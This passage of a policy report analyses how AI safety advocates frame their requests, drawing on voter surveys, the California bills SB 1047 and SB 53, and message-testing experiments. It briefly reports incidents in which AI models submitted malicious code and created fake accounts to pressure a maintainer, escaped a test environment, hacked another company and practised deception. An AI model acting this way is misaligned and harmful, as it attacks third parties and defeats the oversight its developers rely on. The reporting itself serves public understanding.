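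Liability works well when a victim can take an identifiable culprit to court, but it works badly for the worst cases. Nobody can sue after human extinction, and a company could go bankrupt long before it had paid for a lesser catastrophe. People who worry about such cases therefore want penalties for creating the danger, before any harm happens. People who want compensation for a harmed family may see no need for those penalties.

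### What voters would punish

A survey by the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative American research organisation, tested liability on voters. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, report the answers of almost 6,200 Americans, some in a national sample and others in Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Michigan, Tennessee and Utah. Respondents read five scenarios and said whether the AI company should face major fines or penalties. Nationally, the shares who said yes were:

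| What the AI does | Share supporting penalties |
|---|---|
| Convinces a depressed teenager to commit suicide | 70% |
| Gives instructions to a terrorist | 70% |
| Goes rogue and shuts down a power plant | 69% |
| Causes a major error in a legal case | 58% |
| Gives a student incorrect study help | 43% |

The first of these and the rogue system drew practically the same support, even though parents have accused chatbots of doing the first in real life and the rogue system sounds like science fiction. Support seems to depend much more on how bad the harm is than on how familiar it is.

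The question was about what should happen *if* an AI system attacks power plants, so someone who thinks this will never happen can still agree to the fine. Support for the fine therefore doesn't show that voters expect such an attack. Liability is a good request for a sceptical audience because the listener doesn't have to make any forecast. An advocate can tell a legislator that if the companies are right about the safety of their products, they will never have to pay. The scenario is much less severe than extinction, though, and respondents might have answered differently about extinction itself, since nobody would be left to collect a fine.

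Toscano and Stone also ran a randomised test of candidates' positions on AI. Each respondent heard about a Democratic or Republican candidate in their district who supported one of three policies: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting the states' power to regulate AI, or speeding up permits for power plants that serve data centres. Respondents then said whether that position made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Supporting liability for harm to children helped candidates of both parties, and both Trump and Harris voters liked it. Supporting limits on state regulation hurt Republicans in the states that Trump had won most heavily, but not elsewhere.

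Each person was randomly assigned a candidate to hear about, so the differences do come from the positions and parties. The test does not establish whether anyone would really change their vote, and Toscano and Stone advise treating those answers with caution. A respondent who hears a single fact about a candidate gives it more weight than a voter who also knows the candidate's views on abortion and taxes. None of the candidates promised to prevent extinction or loss of control, so the test shows that a present-day request can win votes, but not that it wins more than a request about those dangers would. The institute has also campaigned against federal limits on state AI laws. It said it had worded the questions as neutrally as possible, and some respondents accused it of favouring the AI industry.

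People in the survey also rated statements by public figures without knowing who had made them. Sixty per cent agreed with Pope Leo XIV that people who build AI must cultivate moral discernment and make systems that reflect justice and reverence for life. Forty-four per cent agreed with Senator Josh Hawley that AI works against the working man and installs a rich elite. Thirty-eight per cent agreed with OpenAI's Sam Altman, who promised faster scientific progress, and 35 per cent agreed with David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump who wanted to cut red tape so that American companies win. Marc Andreessen's statement that developing AI is a moral obligation came last, with 32 per cent agreeing and 31 per cent disagreeing.

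Hiding the names stopped people from simply siding with their party. But the statements differ in subject, tone and strength, so we can't tell from the ranking which of these mattered. The pope's statement is also hard to disagree with, and a company could endorse it without changing anything, which is the weakness Stix and Maas warned about. The survey's more specific proposals did just as well or better, so voters evidently don't need a vague statement in order to agree. About 80 per cent wanted Congress to hold AI companies liable for harm to children, and 76 per cent wanted a law that makes employers report layoffs caused by AI.

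### Requests that need the larger danger

Some requests can't be justified well by present-day harms. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. Fraud and harm to children don't justify this ban, because they come from existing systems, which it would leave on sale. A legislator who cares only about such harms will ask why better policing or a safer chatbot wouldn't be enough, and it will be hard to answer honestly without mentioning loss of control.

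The same goes for a limit on the computing power that companies may use in training, or for a treaty to enforce that limit between countries. Mass unemployment is a partial exception, because someone who expects AI to replace nearly all human workers has a reason to stop it even if they think extinction is impossible. But they still have to believe a lot about future technology, which is also why it is hard to persuade people that AI could cause extinction.

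The public may be more open to strong measures than this suggests. In the six-country poll from September 2026, far more people wanted a pause than thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that more than half of the American voters and the experts they surveyed wanted international bodies and non-profits to manage the risks of advanced AI, while only about 26 per cent of voters and 15 per cent of experts would leave this to technology companies. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz (2026) reports that most of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead, which helps answer a common objection in Congress. But "stricter rules" can mean almost anything, and people who tell a pollster they want a pause may not have a reason they could defend in a committee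 hearing.

An advocate who wants a ban should ask for it openly and explain why, but one who wants audits usually doesn't need to bring up extinction unless someone asks.

### California's two bills

California's legislature passed two AI safety bills by Senator Scott Wiener. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. The contents of the bills don't support the idea that SB 53 succeeded because its supporters stopped talking about catastrophe.

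The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described both bills in its analysis of SB 53.

| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those whose models took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and $100 million to train | Those whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties only for companies earning over $500 million a year |
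| Dangerous models | Developers may not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Large developers publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, and must follow their own plan |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut the model down | No such duty |
| Outside audits | Required | Developers say whether they used outside assessors |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% for repeat offences | Up to $1 million per violation |
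| Oversight | A new state board | Advice to the legislature from the Department of Technology |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees | Protection for employees who work on safety risks, but not for contractors |

Under SB 1047, a first offence could have cost a developer about $10 million if its model used $100 million of computing. The attorney general could also have acted over imminent threats to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). People worried about catastrophe want this kind of liability.

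Supporters of SB 1047 did lead with the risk of catastrophe. After the veto, a co-sponsor from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund said in a California State Senate press release that catastrophic threats "may materialize quickly". Some researchers who opposed the bill called its benefits "questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical", in a statement quoted by CalChamber (2024). The largest companies, though, objected mainly on business grounds. According to LAist, Meta told lawmakers that the bill would deter innovation, and Google told them it would make California one of the world's least favourable places for AI companies. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* lists OpenAI and Andreessen's venture capital firm among the other critics. California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) asked for a national approach instead of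 separate state laws. A company can make these objections whether or not it believes in extinction, so arguing for the bill on other grounds wouldn't have removed them.

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not afford to wait for a major disaster before acting. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do, and he pointed out that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known risks.

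Newsom's main objection to the bill he vetoed applies at least as well to SB 53, which he signed. SB 53 uses the same computing-power threshold and reserves its main duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The Chamber and two technology trade groups made this point in 2025, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with a powerful model. So Newsom's stated grounds can't fully explain why he vetoed one bill and signed the other.

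SB 53 still covers loss of control. The law's opening section names this as a danger, along with hacking and biological attacks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It lists a model evading "the control of its frontier developer or user" as one way this could happen, alongside help with weapons and autonomous cyberattacks or crimes. The Chamber of Progress, an industry group that opposed the bill, complained about "hypothetical" risks in a letter that the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) reproduces.

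SB 53 differed from SB 1047 mainly in requiring less of companies. SB 1047 could have stopped a company from releasing a product, while SB 53 mostly makes companies publish their plans, follow them and report serious incidents within 15 days. Anthropic supported SB 53, saying that it formalised what the company and many of its competitors already did, and contrasted it with the "prescriptive technical mandates" in the previous bill. Newsom could also defend signing SB 53 more easily because it followed recommendations from an expert group he had appointed after vetoing SB 1047.

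The bill's supporters came close to what Stix and Maas had in mind. They included the Existential Risk Observatory and the AI safety group Redwood Research, as well as the state's labour federation, a district council of iron workers and Common Sense Media, which works on children's use of technology. These groups are unlikely to all agree on the chance of extinction. The Assembly passed the bill by 45 votes to 7, and an earlier version had passed the Senate with no votes against.

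California's SB 53 passed with major concessions. Late amendments removed the audits planned for 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. Companies must send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but the public can't see them. This protects trade secrets but also hides information about the period before release, which people worried about loss of control would most want to examine. The Center for AI Safety's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* calls the law a "weaker sequel", and Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) found that it matched ten principles of AI governance only partially or vaguely.

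Two bills considered by one governor are too little evidence to establish cause, especially since AI advanced a good deal in the year between them. But the comparison is consistent with the idea that opponents fight costly requirements harder than alarming language. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that Newsom described the law as a blueprint for other states, so an advocate elsewhere can copy it and try to restore the audits.

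### New names for the same work

Governments sometimes keep a policy but change its name. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse, not on bias or freedom of speech. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said its work wouldn't change.

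He seems to have been right about loss of control. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) examines why an Anthropic model submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test and then made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. This suggests that the institute is still interested in uncontrolled AI. If the new name hurt anyone, it was people worried about bias, which is a present harm, so "security" may not be a safe way for advocates to bring both camps together.

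On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. An executive order of the same day told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" when they mean AI, without changing the legal definition, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). An official could now take a request to ban superintelligence as a request to ban chatbots. Anyone who wants such a ban therefore has to describe the systems they mean, for example AI that outperforms people at nearly every kind of mental work.

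The commitments made under the new name are familiar. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. Several of these companies already had safety teams, so the auditors would be the real change. A requirement for outside auditors was also dropped from SB 53. In early December it was too soon to say whether the companies would do anything differently. That will depend partly on whether the auditors can examine models before release and publish what they find.

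## Choosing which harm to lead with

An advocate who has settled on a request, such as outside audits, still has to decide which harm to mention first. Researchers have tested several options, including lost jobs, harm to children and human extinction, on thousands of people. But the experiments measured different things, such as which message people preferred and whether they would sign a petition, so a message can do well in one and badly in another.

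### A ranking of eighteen messages

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages of similar length on 1,063 Americans over two days in October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Respondents said which would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative.

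They used *MaxDiff* (maximum difference scaling), a survey method in which people repeatedly pick the most and least compelling of a few messages. Each of the 1,063 participants answered 15 questions, and each question showed four of the 18 messages at random, so each message appeared about 3,540 times.

The simplest way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people picked it as worst from the number of times they picked it as best, then divide by the number of times it was shown. If people saw a message 3,540 times and picked it as best 1,240 times and as worst 530 times, it would score (1,240 − 530) / 3,540, or about 0.20. Scores range from −1 to 1, and a message scores 0 if people pick it as best and worst equally often.

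Many people will rate every message as important if asked about each one separately. MaxDiff has the advantage of making them choose, as a reader does when deciding which leaflet to pick up.

Jobs came first on average, children second, and weapons of mass destruction in the middle. People were more likely to pick the other three themes as least persuasive, and existential risk did worst. Trippenbach and colleagues say it ranked lowest in every demographic group, but in their detailed results it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

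Messages about weapons beat the ones about inequality and mental health, even though an attack with such weapons could kill millions of people. So people don't reject every message about mass death. They may find it easier to believe in a weapon than in a machine that escapes control. However, the researchers suspect that worries about world security raised the weapons scores that month.

### What a ranking leaves out

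Every MaxDiff question produces one "best" and one "worst", so the scores of the 18 messages have to average about zero, whether all of the messages move people to act or none do. Trippenbach and colleagues had no control group (people who saw no message), so we can't tell from their scores whether any message changed anyone's mind.

A ranking of harms doesn't show whether a message about any of them would make people more likely to act. Suppose 10 per cent of people would write to their representative without prompting. A message about jobs might raise this to 16 per cent, and one about extinction to 14 per cent. People might well rank extinction below jobs, even though the extinction message worked. In another town, the jobs message might leave the figure at 10 per cent and the extinction message might lower it to 8, yet the ranking could be the same.

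A message can also win by repeating what people already think. Someone who has worried about their job for a year will probably pick the message about jobs, but it may not give them any new reason to act. They are also guessing how they would behave, which people do badly. The researchers' own focus groups add to the doubt, because participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

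Three messages are also very few for judging a theme. One mental health message, a personal story about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality, scored so poorly that it pulled down the theme's average. Without it, mental health would have scored about zero. A better writer might also have raised the score for existential risk, though probably not above the score for jobs.

### Why extinction might put people off

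Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for the weakness of extinction messages. People avoid reminders of their own death, and such reminders may make them cling to their existing beliefs. They underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of rapid AI progress sound unrealistic. They also engage more with information that relates to their own lives (the *self-reference effect*), and nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

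The researchers admit that they inferred these explanations from work on other subjects and had no direct experimental evidence about AI. The ranking doesn't help much in choosing between them. If reminders of death were the main problem, the messages about weapons should have done badly too. Underestimating exponential growth should also weaken any warning about jobs that depends on AI improving quickly, but jobs ranked first.

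The self-reference effect fits better, since most people have a job or know a child. But it can be made to fit almost any result. The 1983 television film *The Day After* is an awkward case because it moved public opinion about nuclear war, which nobody in its audience had experienced. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that viewers knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. That is plausible, but someone could have found an equally plausible explanation if the film had not moved public opinion.

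A simpler explanation is that most people think extinction from AI is unlikely, as the polls suggest. A good argument about the odds might help if that is the main obstacle, but it might make things worse if the obstacle is that people can't bear to think about death. An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by measuring how likely people think extinction is before showing them a message.

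The study also uses internet search data, which records something people did. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through the extinction statement of 2023 and Britain's AI summit that November, then rose in August 2025 after news coverage of the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who had confided in a chatbot. This gives some support to leading with harm to children, but it is one burst of news, and the researchers warn that search patterns are volatile.

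Trippenbach and colleagues are campaigners, which matters in judging their study. They work for the campaign agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations and the Seismic Foundation, which looks for ways to mobilise the public on AI. They say warnings of extinction moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want those warnings to fail. But they had a strategy to promote, and they present the test as validating it. Someone should repeat the test with messages written by people who believe extinction is the best argument.

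### Whether extinction distracts from present harms

Critics who believe the distraction hypothesis worry instead that extinction messages work too well, at the expense of concern about present harms.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people altogether, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 3,000 people split equally between Britain and the United States in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They *preregistered* each experiment, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance so that they couldn't quietly change them to suit the results.

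The researchers divided participants at random into four groups. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat to humanity. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and another about benefits. The control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in topic but not in writing quality. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how big their impact would be.

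The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause extinction by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 points in June. If the distraction hypothesis were right, they should also have lowered people's ratings of immediate harms. The table shows the difference from the control group.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
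|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

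A *p-value* is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually treat a p-value below 0.05 as significant. With 69 hypotheses, about three or four would meet that threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values.

Six of the seven changes are in the opposite direction to what the distraction hypothesis predicts, although only the first is significant after adjustment. The exception is the 0.42 fall in impact in May, which narrowly misses significance. That result alone would give critics some reason to worry, but impact rose slightly in the larger June experiment.

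The paper's title is a little stronger than the evidence, since a non-significant result doesn't prove there is no effect. By a back-calculation from the unadjusted June figures, the headlines could have lowered the ratings of likelihood or impact by up to about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale. A drop that small would hardly justify telling people to stop talking about extinction.

Hoes and Gilardi also report that people are much more concerned about immediate harms than about extinction. The difference comes from their ratings of capability and likelihood, since they rated the impact of both kinds of harm about equally. So people mostly thought immediate harms were more probable, and almost anyone would agree, because those harms are already happening.

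The experiments have other limits. Participants read the headlines once and answered straight away, but critics worry about the effect of years of coverage. Participants could also rate every harm highly without having to choose between them. And Hoes and Gilardi didn't set out to test the opposite worry, that messages about present harms make people forget about extinction.

### Attention that runs out

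A person can worry about two harms at once more easily than a newspaper can lead with both or a foundation can fund both. Richards and colleagues' argument was largely about laws and funding, so Hoes and Gilardi's experiments leave much of it untested. The experiments also don't test the complaint, which Price quotes from the *Washington Post*, that people at elite universities obsess "over one kind of catastrophe to the exclusion of many others". Checking that would require looking at what those universities study and fund, which a survey of the public can't show.

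Researchers could test this version by counting news stories, grants and bills about present harms before and after a surge of talk about extinction, such as the one in May 2023. They would also have to estimate what would have happened without the surge, which is hard because ChatGPT was drawing attention to every kind of AI risk at the time.

There is some evidence against the distraction argument. In 2024, California's legislature spent months on SB 1047, a bill about catastrophe, and Governor Newsom still signed more than a dozen other bills on known AI risks. He might have signed more without SB 1047, but it didn't use up all the available attention. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan responded to Hoes and Gilardi's study by saying that he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He thought it had failed both as a claim about what individuals think and as a claim about what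 lobbying coalitions achieve. He said the two camps had often benefited from each other's work, even though they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

This means an advocate who mentions extinction later in a speech probably won't make the audience care less about fraud or children, but could use up time that a committee chair would have spent on those subjects.

### Fearful and hopeful warnings

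Extinction messages had some effect in an experiment with a control group, although the MaxDiff study might suggest that they achieve nothing. For a master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three groups that each read a different article. All three articles explained that advanced AI could lead to catastrophe if people misused it or it got out of control. One concentrated on the dangers, another emphasised promising work to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

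The fearful article raised people's estimates of the risk most. On a seven-point scale, 9 per cent of its readers rated the existential risk from AI as extremely high, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. The share who rated it extremely low was a third of the control group's. The article also increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. The hopeful article increased support slightly more than the others, but the differences were too small to rule out chance, so this experiment doesn't prove that hope builds more support for regulation than fear does.

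Roniger also asked readers how the articles made them feel and whether they believed them. People who felt more fear supported regulation more, and so did people who thought regulation would work. Readers found the fearful article less credible than the others, which reduced its effect somewhat. These findings suggest describing the danger plainly and then explaining how the proposed rule would reduce it, which is also common advice for health warnings. The findings are less certain than the comparisons between articles, because Roniger randomly assigned the articles but not the readers' feelings. People who already favored regulation may have been more likely to feel afraid.

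Roniger wrote all the articles, one for each tone, so they may have differed in ways besides emotion. She also warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. The basic comparison is still useful. People who read about catastrophic AI, even in a frightening article, were more likely to support regulating it than people who read nothing.

A single sentence seems to have much less effect than an article. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, an earlier experiment, some people read that AI "could spell the end of humanity", along with a general warning about danger and disruption. Of them, 55 per cent supported developing AI, compared with 58 per cent of those who read no message and 59 per cent of those who read an optimistic sentence. Adding pictures of menacing robots from films made no difference, so an advocate probably needn't worry much if an editor illustrates an article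 with a picture of the Terminator.

The extinction argument may need more time than other arguments because a listener has to accept more about future technology. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) examines a longer exposure by surveying people before and after a book talk at Harvard in March 2026. The survey had no comparison group, and the people at the talk had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, so the results are weak evidence of how a busy legislator would respond.

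### An article about everyday harms

Messages about present harms also work when tested against a control group. In May 2024, researchers surveyed 3,165 Americans and gave some a mock news article of about 400 words on the damage AI could do to jobs, health care, public safety and education. Others read an article of similar length on AI's benefits in those areas, and a control group read only a definition of AI.

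The negative article lowered support for developing AI by 0.67 points on a seven-point scale but raised support for federal regulation by only 0.21 points. The positive article raised support for developing AI but did not reduce support for regulation.

The negative article turned people against AI much more (0.67) than it turned them towards government rules (0.21), which matters to an advocate who wants safety testing. One possible reason is that most people already wanted rules, leaving less room for an increase. Another is that a list of harms doesn't explain what the government could do about them. The article also made readers slightly less confident that science solves more problems than it creates, which an advocate may not want.

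Because the article covered several harms at once, we can't tell which of them worked. The groups may have differed in patience as well as in what they read, because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, and the control group had no article to skip.

### Job losses

Jobs ranked first in the MaxDiff results, and political consultants have also taken an interest in them. Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm led by David Shor, combined polls with tests of more than 1,000 short political videos in its March 2026 slides, *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis*. In the polls, 79 per cent of Americans were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from losing their jobs to AI.

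The firm tested its videos in survey experiments and found that "AI-specific populism" raised support for Democrats more than other topics did. Its sample script warns that AI will destroy most jobs within five years and accuses big companies of planning to keep the profits. It then promises a new job to anyone who loses one to AI, with their income protected up to $250,000 and their health care and housing guaranteed. The script says the companies and billionaires who profit from AI will pay for this.

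This is the wrong outcome for someone who wants AI to be safer. A video could win votes for Democrats without making anyone want models tested before release, and the script contains no call for such testing. The script also combines a threat, a villain and a generous plan, and the plan may account for most of the effect, since job guarantees and free health care might be popular without any mention of AI.

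ITIF, an American think tank that favours technological growth, attacks the slides in *Polling as Propaganda* as a campaign tool presented as research. One question it criticises made people choose between helping workers, even if this limited technology companies' profits, and helping companies innovate, even if this eliminated jobs. Respondents chose helping workers by 58 per cent to 20. ITIF calls the choice false because new technology can raise productivity and so benefit workers too.

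It also objects to the script's claim that AI is "projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years, saying that mainstream economics offers nothing close to that number. This is the most serious criticism. If the number helped the video persuade people, an advocate who leaves it out to be honest can't expect the same success, and one who repeats it will struggle when a legislator asks where it came from.

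Some of ITIF's other complaints are weaker. It says Blue Rose primed respondents with loaded phrases about a rigged economy and a stacked deck, but the phrase it quotes about technology stacking the deck comes from the firm's summary, not from a survey question. It also says Blue Rose buried a more balanced result, in which 44 per cent were optimistic about AI's development and 41 per cent pessimistic. That result is on the same slide as the alarming one ITIF contrasts it with, that 69 per cent thought AI smarter than humans would be mostly harmful.

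Blue Rose had faced doubts about its methods before. Balloon Juice's *Late Night Open Thread* (2025) quotes an August 2025 *Rolling Stone* report that the firm had called warnings about President Trump's "rising authoritarianism" highly unconvincing. Critics complained that the firm doesn't share its methodology and wondered who fills in its online surveys. Eschaton's *The Message Factory* (2025) agrees that the tested messages were terrible but makes a better objection, that people can dislike a sentence and still care about its subject. Respondents in the MaxDiff study could likewise have disliked its three messages about existential risk and still cared about the risk.

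### Whether worry about jobs leads to action

A larger experiment came closer to measuring what people do. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Some read a statement by an invented politician who warned that AI and automation would destroy jobs and promised to protect workers. Others read an optimistic or balanced statement, and a control group read none. The researchers then asked participants whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three petitions, each matching one of the statements.

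In the control group, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points but had no significant effect on people's willingness to sign a petition. The balanced statement increased demand for intervention by 4 points but made people 3.5 points less willing to sign a petition.

About 43 per cent of the whole sample said they would sign, but only about 3 per cent did so on the petition website. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again a couple of months later, they found no remaining difference in policy views between the groups. The effect of a single reading had worn off, which isn't surprising after an American presidential election and the fall of the German government.

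UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes another experiment, on timing, in which the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024. They told three groups that AI capable of replacing many workers would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a control group no date. The nearer dates didn't increase support for retraining or a universal basic income. Only the 2060 forecast significantly increased worry about losing jobs, perhaps because people found it more believable.

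Menon and Zhang kept the harm the same and changed only the date, and bringing it closer didn't help. Advocates often assume that people prefer messages about jobs to messages about extinction because the harm is closer. But these messages differ in many other ways, and how believable the harm is may matter more than how soon it happens.

### Choosing between the messages

Extinction came last of the 18 messages in Trippenbach and colleagues' ranking, yet Roniger's articles about catastrophe raised support for regulation. Both results can be true, because even the least popular message can be better than saying nothing. The ranking also used short messages, while Roniger used whole articles that explained how a catastrophe might happen.

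Jobs came first in the ranking, but Battiston and colleagues' warning about jobs didn't lead more people to sign a petition. People who say a message about jobs would make them act may already be willing to act on that subject. In the control group, 17 per cent chose the petition to protect workers without reading any statement. The warning may also have persuaded people that it was up to politicians to act.

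Battiston and colleagues found that a warning about jobs increased demand for government action, while Menon and Zhang found no such change when they varied the date in their forecast. The invented politician in the first study promised to protect workers, whereas Menon and Zhang only gave a forecast. The promise may explain the difference, which would fit Roniger's finding about people who expected regulation to work, but nobody has tested this directly.

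For a short message to a general American audience, opening with jobs or children is probably better. The evidence for this comes mostly from what people say they prefer, and it predates the extinction warnings of September 2026, which may have made the subject more familiar. Nothing in the experiments suggests that an advocate should hide the risk of extinction. Hoes and Gilardi found little sign that discussing it reduces concern about present harms, and Roniger found that discussing it can help.

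Whether to lead with jobs or harm to children should depend on what the speaker is asking for. A model can pass every safety test and still replace an accountant, so a speech about unemployment leads to retraining, taxes or income support. A speech about a chatbot that encouraged a teenager's suicide leads to testing and liability. Harm to children ranked second to jobs, but messages about it were the most consistent. Toscano and Stone's experiment on election candidates also found that liability for harm to children appealed to supporters of both parties. Harm to children is therefore a better opening than jobs for most of the safety practices in the previous section.

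None of these studies compared messages about jobs, children and extinction with no message at all and reported how each affected support for the same safety practice. That experiment would tell us more than another ranking, and it should also include fraud and cyberattacks, which were not a separate theme among the 18 messages. For now, an advocate who plans to open with a hospital cyberattack can rely only on the managers' own answers, though these are probably a better guide to that audience than a national ranking.

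## Ordering the argument and choosing examples and speakers

An advocate who opens with a cyberattack on a hospital still has to connect that example to the request, and decide whether to mention loss of control before making it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports a test of one way to do this. Engagious, a focus group firm, played messages about AI risk to conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on 28 and 29 July 2026, then rewrote the messages and held a second round on 13 and 20 August.

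### From present problems to specific rules

The sequence that Engagious recommends has four steps:

1. Problems that people already see, such as lost jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and loss of privacy.
2. A recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked other organisations and practised deception.
3. Future dangers, including people who use AI to cause a catastrophe or to control others, and AI that threatens humans by itself.
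4. Six specific rules: government testing of AI systems, incident reporting, a "kill switch" for emergencies, tighter export controls on AI chips, freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing, and more say for citizens over data centres.

The firm expected the first step to earn the speaker enough credibility to raise the third.

In a *dial test*, each member of a focus group turns a dial up or down while a message plays to show how they are reacting. Researchers can then see which sentences people responded well or badly to, which a questionnaire at the end would miss. A consultancy used this "moment-to-moment" method for Narrative Strategies' *Bridging the Ideological Divide* to look for lines in an advertisement that would appeal to voters inside and outside Trump's movement.

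A dial records a listener's reaction but not the reason. Someone may turn the dial down because a claim sounds false or frightening, or because they dislike the person being quoted. Each reaction also depends on what came before, so a sentence that does well in the third minute might fail as an opening line.

In the first round, people supported the six rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The weak part of the script was its case for worrying, which cited warnings from three heads of AI companies, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

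For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with a simple account of how OpenAI's models had broken into another company, Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the future dangers no longer struck people as fearmongering. The new script also included an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and participants responded by mentioning *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Star Trek*. The comparison doesn't seem to have done any damage here, though advocates tend to dread it.

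The conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly. They mistrusted bureaucracy and preferred specific rules to the general idea of "more regulation." Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government would enforce them competently. Conservatives worried more about China getting advanced chips, and some of the men feared that the United States would restrain itself while China carried on. Most of those men supported a binding international agreement, which is a bigger request than anything on the list of six.

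### What two rounds of focus groups can't prove

Engagious reports no group sizes or dial scores and had no control group. Suppose 20 conservatives took part in each round, and 8 found the future dangers believable in July and 13 in August. Chance alone would produce an improvement at least that big more than one time in ten.

The scripts also differed in at least three ways. Engagious added the Hugging Face story and the remark about science fiction, and replaced the claim that AI is "making people dumber" with the claim that AI is dehumanising. The earlier claim hadn't worked because users didn't think it applied to them. Any of these changes could have made the audience more receptive to what followed.

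The order is the least tested part. Engagious started from the theory that present problems should come first and doesn't report trying any other order. A script that opened with the break-in might have done better. The firm also tested an optimistic script for the other side, and participants didn't believe its promises about health, food and "infinitely patient" AI tutors. But a real opponent would probably write a better script, and would attack the safety script directly.

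The main finding is still plausible. Menon and Zhang's experiment on job losses hinted that how believable a harm is may matter more than how soon it arrives, and an event that has already happened is easier to believe than a forecast. An advocate can reasonably begin with present harms and move to later ones in a first draft. Whether this order misleads people when the speaker cares more about the later harms is a separate question.

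### What happened at Hugging Face

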